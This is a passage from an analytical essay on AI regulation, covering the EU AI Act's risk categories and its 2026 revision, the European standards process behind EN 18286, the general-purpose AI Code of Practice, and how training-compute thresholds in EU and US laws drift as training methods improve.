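- High-risk systems. Companies may sell these, but they must first assess the risks, check the training data, write technical documentation and make sure that a person can oversee the system. Software that sorts CVs is in this category.
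- Systems with transparency duties. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it.
- Everything else, such as spam filters. The Act leaves these systems almost unregulated.

A system's category depends on its purpose, so the same technology can fall into different categories. A language model that ranks job applicants is part of a high-risk system, but using the same model to recommend films carries no special duties. The categories can also overlap. A chatbot that interviews applicants is high-risk and must also make clear that it is a machine.

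### Two routes into high risk

The product route covers AI in goods that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, the AI must be a safety component of such a product or the product itself, and the product must require a safety assessment by an outside body. AI that guides a surgical robot is a typical example.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed uses cover eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit and welfare), policing, migration, and justice and elections.

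A company can still decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The company must document its reasons and enter the system in a public database. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by the network of campaign groups European Digital Rights (EDRi), calls this exemption a "huge victory for industry lobbyists" because it lets companies judge their own systems.

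### The older law behind the product route

Until the 1980s the European Community tried to write detailed technical rules for one product after another. Member governments had to agree unanimously, and a single directive could take many years. In 1985 they adopted the New Approach, under which legislators would set only the essential safety requirements and European standards bodies would work out the details. A manufacturer that followed the standards could presume that its product met the law. Independent inspection firms, known as notified bodies, would check the riskier products.

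This method has lasted for four decades, although the EU overhauled it in 2008 and has rewritten many of the laws that use it. For example, legislators replaced the first machinery directive, from 1989, in 2006 and again in 2023 but kept the basic method.

The AI Act adopts nearly all of the EU's product safety system, including the notified bodies and the CE mark that manufacturers put on compliant goods. It also applies this system to the uses it lists as high-risk, such as software that helps officials examine asylum claims, although such software has little in common with physical products like lifts.

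Slater and Simmons would call the New Approach a critical antecedent. By 2021 the Commission had decades of experience with the method and a network of firms that could carry out inspections. Some apparent choices about AI therefore followed from a decision about product safety that governments had made in 1985.

### Was it a mistake to treat AI as a product?

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that lawmakers make a "basic categorical error" when they keep fitting AI into categories made for older technologies, such as products, platforms or infrastructure. Product law concentrates on when a system enters the market and on particular uses of it. By then developers have already decided what the system can do. Product law also looks for harm to individuals, so it can miss how one widely used system changes what a whole society reads and believes.

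They would instead treat the most powerful AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that institutions should check the power of these systems much as they check the power of governments and companies. They don't claim that the systems are conscious or should have legal personhood.

The criticism is strongest against the rules for very capable, general systems. It is less convincing for software that scores loan applications, because an inspector can test a given system for a specific harm. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also accept that policymakers often borrow successfully from older frameworks. The AI Act also goes beyond product law, since its high-risk requirements cover bias and human oversight as well as physical safety, which is why EDRi wants AI in machinery to stay under them.

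The product model could last even if it was a mistake. The EU has kept its definition of a GMO despite similar complaints from plant scientists.

### How general-purpose AI got its own chapter

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models. In *EU AI Act High Risk Law*, Godsoe quotes the writer Pieter Garicano, who described the original plan as "regulating outcomes rather than capabilities". That plan had a gap, because a general-purpose model has no single use to classify.

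The member governments first tried to extend the existing high-risk category. The position the Council adopted in December 2022 would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could serve high-risk uses. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed separate duties for what it called foundation models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that November and preferred codes of conduct. The deal reached in December 2023 put the duties in a separate chapter.

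The new chapter applies to models, whatever people use them for. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, identified mainly by training compute, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on high-risk systems.

This is a clear case of layering. Legislators kept the four categories and added a second system of regulation on top. By 2023 they had spent two years bargaining over the high-risk rules, so starting over would have endangered many of their compromises.

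The 2026 revision of the Act expanded the AI Office's role by giving it sole responsibility for many of the AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep some areas, including regulated products and critical infrastructure. If more of the important uses of AI come to run on such models, the AI Office could become the main regulator even if the risk categories never change.

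### The first revision

The Commission proposed the revision, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council approved the revision on 29 June, and their presidents signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have started.

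| Feature | Original Act | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for Annex III systems | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Sexual images of real people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban on AI systems that make them | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| AI in machinery | High-risk duties apply directly | Equivalent duties move into machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
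| Safety components | Broader definition | Excludes AI used only for things like convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety |
| Staff training in AI | Companies must ensure sufficient knowledge | Companies must take measures to support it |

The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and to governments that had not set up the necessary authorities. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli considers the missing authorities the bigger problem, because companies can show compliance without standards, but the law cannot work without national enforcers.

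The new dates will also leave more systems outside the rules. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties start needs to comply only if its developer significantly changes the design. Selling one unit before the deadline is enough to exempt identical units sold later. EDRi warns that this rewards companies for rushing systems to market. Many systems may soon lose the exemption because developers update software often, but that depends on what counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

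### How much of the structure survived

The revision kept all four risk categories and both routes into the high-risk category. Its treatment of machinery is the hardest change to reconcile with that continuity. It moved machinery from Section A of Annex I, where the high-risk duties apply directly, to Section B, where most of them don't. Cars and aircraft were already in Section B. EDRi calls the move "a significant structural change", because machinery law deals mainly with physical safety and was never meant to cover bias or the monitoring of workers.

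Article 6 still classifies the relevant AI in machines as high-risk, but the category's function has moved to another law. Whether workers lose protection depends on the requirements that the Commission now has to write.

More products could follow. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which duties companies can skip where the law on their product gives equal or better protection. Eleven product laws remain in Section A. If the Commission lets companies skip many duties, the product route could lose much of its practical effect without anyone repealing it.

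The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the revision changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Raposo praises the new ban on intimate images but argues that most of the Act's problems come from its design. The same standards are supposed to work in hospitals, police forces and schools, but a standard that suits one may be almost meaningless in another. Too few notified bodies can assess products under several laws at once. Raposo argues that postponing the duties solves neither problem and only prolongs the uncertainty.

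Most of these complaints concern the procedures for meeting the rules. The EU could write separate standards for hospitals, or approve more notified bodies, without changing which systems count as high-risk. Raposo therefore makes a stronger case for repairing the Act than for replacing its categories.

Martin Ebers, a law professor, goes further in *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence*, arguing that important provisions are not truly based on risk and regulate too much in some areas and too little in others. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, publicised his finding that the high-risk classification lacks adequate empirical support. Ebers still thinks the Act contains the tools to fix these problems.

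Lawmakers also have good reason to leave the structure alone for now. The high-risk duties have never applied, so nobody has seen which of them fail in practice. Companies that started preparing for 2026 can still use most of that work in 2027. EDRi adds that reopening rules before they apply turns implementation into "a de facto second legislative arena" and gives companies a reason to lobby when they should be preparing.

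This argument will weaken with time. If the categories are unchanged in 2035, that could be because they work well or because changing them has become too expensive.

### The Act's own means of change

The Commission can amend the Annex III list through a delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers the legislators gave it. It can add a use that is at least as risky as those already on the list, or remove one that no longer poses a high risk. Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, or six if either extends the period. Adding a ninth area to the list or changing the prohibited practices would take a new law.

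The Commission has not yet used its power to amend Annex III. The revision postponed this power along with the high-risk duties, because both are in the same part of the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the power takes effect only on 2 December 2027.

Reviews have begun, but slowly. *Article 112* requires the European Commission to check the prohibitions and the listed uses every year, and the eight areas by August 2028. The Commission must also review the whole Act by August 2029, including whether the EU needs a separate AI agency, and assess enforcement by August 2031.

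The European Commission published its first yearly check, the *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. Most governments that took part in the consultation a year earlier saw no need to change the prohibitions, and many said the same about Annex III. They thought it was too early to judge rules that had only just begun to apply or did not yet apply. One government suggested banning AI built to develop or spread malware, but the Commission thought existing laws probably covered the danger.

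By the time this report came out, negotiators had agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images without consent. Around the new year of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced huge numbers of such images of real women. The public outcry led to agreement on a ban within a few months, which the yearly review had not done. So far the EU has changed the Act through ordinary legislation, supposedly the slow method, and has not used the quick one.

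### High-risk categories outside the EU

Several other lawmakers have adopted or considered categories that resemble the EU's. The table gives five examples.

| Place | Category | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | High-impact AI | Parliament passed the law in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026 |
| Vietnam | High-risk AI | The National Assembly passed the law in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026 |
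| Colorado | High-risk AI systems | The governor signed the law in May 2024, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect |
| Virginia | High-risk AI systems | The legislature passed a bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it |
| Canada | High-impact systems | The government introduced a bill in 2022, which lapsed in January 2025 |

South Korea's category covers uses such as medical devices, recruitment and loan decisions, much like the EU's list. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the rules have hardly been tested.

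Colorado shows how easily a high-risk category can disappear before anyone depends on it. Its original law would have required companies to guard against discrimination by high-risk AI systems, meaning those that make or strongly influence important decisions about people. After heavy opposition from business, legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026 and then replaced the law. The new law takes effect in 2027. It drops the high-risk label and many of the duties, but still covers AI used in important decisions about things like jobs, housing and credit.

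The EU has passed and postponed its high-risk rules but not yet applied them, which is the position Colorado's rules were in. The EU's rules are harder to repeal, because in Colorado a single legislature and governor could make the decision. The adoption of the high-risk category abroad does little to protect the EU's rules from repeal. South Korea's law doesn't depend on them, and Korean companies would lose nothing at home if the EU repealed them.

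### What could hold the EU's categories in place

The rules' most active defenders are campaign groups. EDRi wrote its criticism of the revision jointly with eight other organisations, including Amnesty International. They had pushed hard to keep the public database entry for companies that exempt their own systems, and it survived with less information. But they could not prevent the delay or the change for machinery, which industry and the German government wanted. Job applicants and borrowers, whom the rules are supposed to protect, have no comparable organisation of their own.

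Businesses that earn money from the rules could become stronger defenders of them. In Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), the head of TIC Council, which represents inspection and certification companies, complained that many governments had missed the deadline for naming authorities. Until those authorities were named, her members could not get approval to assess AI systems. These companies will have much more to defend once they have hired staff and signed up customers. For now, many of the regulated companies are glad to wait. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the postponement.

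Other laws already depend on the categories, and the revision increased that dependence. The Commission must now copy the high-risk requirements into machinery law, and EU aviation law refers to them in more places than before. The revision also created a list of codes that governments will use to record which kinds of AI each notified body may assess. To abolish the high-risk category, a later legislature would also have to amend all of these.

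Any further change must go through the same three institutions as the original Act. They agreed on the revision in about eight months, partly because the duties would otherwise have started in August 2026. That deadline helped those who wanted a delay, but it won't help anyone who wants to abolish the categories after the duties have started, because the existing rules will stay in force while the institutions argue.

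No other general AI law can compete with the Act inside the EU, but laws for particular products can replace its rules one sector at a time. This happened first with machinery. Proposals to move many more products out of the high-risk rules failed in 2026, though their supporters can now cite machinery as a precedent.

The risk categories rest on a system's intended purpose, which may prove almost as unstable as the numerical threshold in the general-purpose chapter, which moves with the technology. An office assistant built on a general-purpose model can both write a menu and rank job applicants. If a company turns such a system to a high-risk use, the Act gives it the duties of a developer. That works if the company notices the change in use, but a small firm whose manager pastes twenty CVs into a chatbot may not know that the law could now treat it as the provider of a high-risk system.

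## Technical standards for AI

The AI Act contains little detail on how developers of high-risk systems should meet their duties, because the EU has left such technical matters to standards bodies since 1985. Most of the European AI standards are still drafts, although one might expect AI standards to freeze sooner than other arrangements, since economists' best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, is a standard.

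### How a standards body works

The main international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. All four are private associations of national bodies, such as BSI in Britain. The national bodies nominate experts to committees, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time.

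A working group writes a draft, and the national bodies then collect public comments and vote on it. They usually vote again on the final text. At ISO, each country on the committee has one vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of those countries approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. CEN and CENELEC also take population into account, so a group of small countries cannot adopt a standard alone.

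ISO and CEN review every standard at least once every five years, and their members then confirm, revise or withdraw it. ISO 9001, the best-known quality management standard, dates from 1987 and has been revised several times.

Standards are voluntary unless a customer or a law requires them, but world trade rules oblige governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A law can also name a standard. Colorado's original AI law, which never took effect, listed ISO/IEC 42001 among the frameworks a company could base its risk management on.

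### SC 42 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. Its projects range from testing the robustness of neural networks to using AI to nudge people's behaviour. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI by setting a policy, deciding who is responsible, assessing the risks, checking the results and improving. The standard doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach.

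A company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it follows the standard. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*, a certificate lasts three years, with smaller audits in the second and third years. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, became the first major cloud provider to announce a certificate in November 2024, and it passed its first yearly audit a year later.

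There seems to be no reliable public count of how many firms have adopted ISO/IEC 42001. For comparison, ISO/IEC 27001, a similar standard for information security published in 2005, had more than 70,000 certificates by the end of 2022. If ISO/IEC 42001 grows at a similar pace, most of the companies that will eventually depend on it have not adopted it yet.

The standard had a head start in Europe too, because the European committee on AI, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, can adopt SC 42's work. But the European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. It found that the two texts differ fundamentally in their definitions of risk and in the purposes of their management systems. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, while the Act addresses harm to people.

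JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) offers firms that already use ISO/IEC 42001 a mapping between their existing system and the Act's duties, so they don't have to start again. The international standard gained users by being early, but that didn't give it legal status in Europe.

### What presumption of conformity adds

A European standard becomes a harmonised standard for the AI Act once the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Under the "presumption of conformity", authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

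Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a cautious company has good reasons to use them. A company that meets the Act in its own way must persuade the authorities that its method is good enough. If it follows the harmonised standard, the authorities have to show that something is wrong. For some biometric systems, a developer that applies harmonised standards in full can also assess its own system, while one that doesn't must pay a notified body to do it.

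The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest required the Commission to disclose the standards at issue in that case. Private committees are therefore writing texts with legal effects. The Commission's observers at JTC 21 advise on the law but have no vote. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and it can withdraw or restrict a citation if Parliament or a member government objects.

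### The missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC created JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act and three years before the Act became law. On 22 May 2023 the Commission formally asked them for standards on high-risk systems, to be ready by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

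Slides in a Council of the EU document attribute the delay to the difficulty of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. The Commission had reviewed the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together.

In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts who were already active would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, the boards would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

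The measures did not guarantee approval. EN 18286 went to the national bodies first, and ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed in January 2026 because too few countries supported it and those countries represented too little of the population. The committee received 1,288 comments and revised the text. CEN and CENELEC published it in July, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, which made it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act.

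EN 18286 covers only the duty to have a quality management system. The European Parliament's research service noted in October that all the other harmonised standards, including those on risk management, human oversight, bias and cybersecurity, were still in development.

### The QWERTY dispute

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David used the typewriter to explain how a standard can become locked in. Remington began selling machines with an early version of the QWERTY layout in the 1870s. When typists later took up touch typing, most of them learned it on QWERTY. Employers bought the machines that typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout.

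David identified three conditions behind this. The machine and the typist's skill were useful only together. The layout became cheaper for each user as more people adopted it. Retraining a typist was expensive, while a manufacturer could rearrange the keys at little cost. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments suggesting that its gain in speed would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

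The economists Liebowitz and Margolis challenged that evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). The Navy study was badly documented, and Dvorak was probably involved in it. In a 1956 government experiment, typists who switched needed about 25 four-hour days of training to regain their old speed. If Dvorak's layout is barely better, staying with QWERTY was a sensible choice and not a market failure.

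The two sides disagree about whether QWERTY is inferior, but both accept that it lasted. Computers now let anyone change layouts in seconds, yet hardly anyone does. That persistence matters more to the question of freezing than how fast typists were in the 1940s.

But a management standard is easier to abandon than a keyboard layout. Two companies can trade while following different risk procedures, so each gains less from using the same standard as everyone else. The gain comes mainly from customers, auditors and authorities who recognise one certificate and not another. The presumption of conformity adds to it, which makes EN 18286 more likely to become locked in than a similar standard without legal status.

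### Why it pays to arrive early

*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, examines who gains from international standard-setting. For most products ISO and IEC have no serious rival, so a country that dislikes a draft has nowhere else to take it. Influence depends on learning about a proposal early and arriving with an agreed position. Those who arrive late find the main choices already made and may have to pay to redesign their products.

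Büthe and Mattli expected European firms to have more influence on ISO standards than American firms. A typical European country has one national standards body, which passes information between ISO and domestic industry. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, and news of ISO's work often reached American firms too late. Their surveys of European and American firms supported this expectation, although they relied on the firms' assessments of their own influence.

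Nationality may matter less in AI. Large American companies can join national committees through their European offices. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report on JTC 21 by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, opens with an executive of the American company Oracle celebrating its leading role in AI standards. The advantage of being early probably applies more widely. JTC 21's emergency measures reserved the most delayed drafts for people already active. Anyone whose comment is held until the second edition of a standard will have to persuade companies that have already built their procedures around the first.

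### Who sits on JTC 21

More than 300 experts from 24 countries were involved in JTC 21's plenary meeting in May 2025, along with over 1,000 people in national committees that follow its work, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*. It is hard to find out whom the experts work for, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each one.

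*Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) cites Corporate Europe Observatory's finding that 55 per cent of 143 committee members came from companies or consultancies. But the Commission cites the committee's own survey from spring 2025, in which campaign groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half.

The survey had responses from 146 of 195 eligible people. If just under half of those responses came from industry, its share of all 195 could be anywhere from about 37 to 62 per cent, depending on how many of the 49 people who didn't answer are from industry. The two counts may also classify self-employed consultants differently. The safest conclusion is that industry has roughly half the seats.

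Influence depends on more than seats, because a large company can afford to send people to every meeting for years. The EU tries to compensate with grants for work on standards of all kinds, giving about €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group that produced EN 18286.

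Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and apply stricter rules on conflicts of interest. The Commission replied that such rules would exclude AI developers, whose expertise the committee needs. This is a good reason not to ban interested experts, but it hardly justifies withholding who they are from the public. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

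### The Code of Practice as a stopgap

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Developers instead use a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that thirteen experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting, with more than 1,000 participants. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many others signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

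The AI Act lets developers rely on the code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard appears, so legislators meant the code as a stopgap. Following the code does not give developers a presumption of conformity.

Some stopgaps have lasted a long time. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948, while they waited for an international trade organisation. The US Congress never approved that organisation, and the provisional agreement governed world trade for 47 years. The EU's voluntary code on disinformation, from 2018, remained in place after the EU passed a law on online platforms, and became a formal code of conduct under that law in 2025. But the New Deal's relief organisations closed once the emergency had passed.

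These cases suggest that a stopgap lasts when it is still needed and its replacement fails to arrive, though they are too few to show how often stopgaps become permanent. Both conditions hold for the Code of Practice. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems took nearly 41 months from the Commission's request. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in December 2026 and the work took as long, the first would arrive in spring 2030.

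Others are already building on the code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers one of its commitments, on who within a company is responsible for managing large-scale risks. It interprets the commitment using the methods lawyers apply to legislation, and ends with recommendations and a detailed checklist. The code's main ideas are likelier to last than the code itself, because the drafters of any harmonised standard that replaces it will probably start from procedures that the largest developers already follow.

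### What has frozen so far

Unfinished standards cannot have frozen, and EN 18286 is too new to have done so. But the choice of who writes the standards shows some signs of freezing. After CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines, the EU gave companies more time to comply, and the work stayed with the same committee.

The standards bodies earn money by selling standards, so they have strong reasons to defend their position. Consultants and certification firms may later defend the standards too. For now, companies have built more on ISO/IEC 42001 and the Code of Practice than on EN 18286, because the duties that EN 18286 supports do not apply yet.

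Revising a harmonised standard requires broad agreement among the national bodies and then a new citation by the Commission. In principle, it would be easier for the Commission to take over the work. If the standards are late or inadequate, it can adopt its own "common specifications", subject to a vote by member governments, and these carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

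The main obstacle to a rival is therefore expertise. Only CEN, CENELEC and a third European body, ETSI, may write harmonised standards, and the Commission would need many of the same specialists to write its own specifications. This dependence protects JTC 21 even when it performs badly, but it would matter less if the Commission's AI Office built up a large technical staff.

EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 regulate how a company works, so faster chips or larger models do not automatically change whom the standards cover. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice is more exposed to such changes because it applies only to the most powerful models, which the AI Act identifies mainly by training compute.

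## Training-compute thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to run for a little over three months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the figure in several American laws.

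### Why lawmakers chose compute

In 2023 lawmakers wanted to regulate the most capable models without burdening everyone else. Nobody can be sure what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it, but its developer can calculate the training compute from the plans. A law based on compute can therefore apply before release, or even before training starts. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and start-ups.

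Training compute also tracked capability fairly well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 tests. Each tenfold increase in compute raised capability by roughly the same amount.

### How a placeholder spread

The figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which made developers of models above that line report their safety tests to the government. No publicly known model had crossed it at the time. The research group Epoch AI put GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 2 × 10²⁵. The threshold was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department set technical conditions to replace it, which the department was supposed to keep up to date. The department had not finished setting them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

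State laws have kept the order's compute threshold even though the order itself is no longer in force. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations", the same phrase the order used. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Illinois adopted the same figure in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

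New York at first wrote a more elaborate rule. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute to train. It also covered smaller models that developers had trained on the outputs of such a model, a technique called distillation, if the compute cost more than $5 million. In 2026 the state amended the act to match California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that both states now use the same compute and revenue figures. To match California, New York gave up its separate test for distilled models, which was aimed at a known weakness of compute thresholds.

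In December 2023, the EU settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, low enough to include GPT-4. Models above the threshold are presumed to pose large-scale risks, but a developer can argue that its model does not. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing such risks on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users.

| Law or bill | Compute figure | Other tests | Status |
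|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission can add models below the line | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Strictest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
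| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER bill | 10²⁶ | Stricter duties above set levels of revenue and AI spending | In a House committee in September 2026 |

### Capable models below the line

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This weakens the case for a threshold of 10²⁶. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic that the count includes reinforcement learning, so it is close to the total that California's law uses. A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still be above 10²⁶.

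One large model is enough to make a company a "frontier developer" in California. But according to National Law Review, frontier developers must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. A company could therefore remain under the law because of one very large model even if most of its releases needed no report.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models if used alone, and that it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He also said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute. Developers can easily measure their own training compute but usually keep the figures secret, so regulators mostly have to rely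 on what companies report.

### The arithmetic of drift

Ho and colleagues estimated how fast the compute needed for a given level of capability is falling. Their model is:

capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the training methods. *k* averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in several sizes trained the same way. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods therefore cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, every year.

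At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in about 15 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 6 = 1.29 years). The table also shows a slower and a faster rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for 10²⁶ to fall to 10²⁵ | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 25 months | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Sixfold | 15 months | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| Ninefold | 13 months | 1.4 × 10²³ |

When Ho and colleagues look only at the models with the best methods, their central estimate is ninefold. On the sixfold estimate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would have taken less than a two-hundredth of that by October 2026, far below the European threshold.

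These numbers are very uncertain. The three Llama generations gave yearly gains of about four-, five- and twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The rate may also differ for very large models, but Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to check. They left out distilled models, for which training compute alone is a poor guide to capability. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) notes that distillation can produce powerful models with a fraction of the operations. I would not rely on 15 months as a forecast, but Anthropic's disclosure makes it hard to believe that the true gain is close to zero.

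This is a clear example of drift. The law's threshold is still 10²⁶ operations, but models trained with that much compute become more capable each year, so increasingly capable models fall below the threshold.

Growing training budgets cause drift in the opposite direction, by pushing more models over the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. These projections may be too high if outsiders have overestimated other companies' compute as they did Anthropic's. The two kinds of drift don't cancel out, because by 2030 the same threshold could cover dozens of models that are no longer considered remarkable while missing a small one that can help someone build a weapon.

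### A first filter and its alternatives

Defenders of thresholds argue that they are useful, not that danger begins at a particular number. In comments on a California policy report, LawAI, a legal research group, argued that most characteristics governments regulate are matters of degree, and that thresholds still help keep rules narrow and proportionate. It also warned that compute figures are especially likely to become obsolete and would need updating.

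On this view, a threshold only selects the models that deserve a closer look, and testing then determines whether they are dangerous. That seems right to me, but it is an argument for a low threshold. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer runs some unnecessary tests, whereas the law may not require any tests of a dangerous model that it misses. A threshold of 10²⁶ in 2023 missed few dangerous models because hardly any existed then.

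The most direct alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. Anthropic (2026) suggested in its June policy framework that a capability threshold might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether such a law applies to it, so a cheap first filter would still be useful. A test score written into a statute would also become outdated, because most AI tests become too easy within years or even months, as Ho and colleagues note.

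Pretraining loss is another candidate. It measures how well a model predicts text before later training, so it does reflect better methods. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it in November 2026 as a basis for limits that laboratories would adopt voluntarily. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example: three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability.

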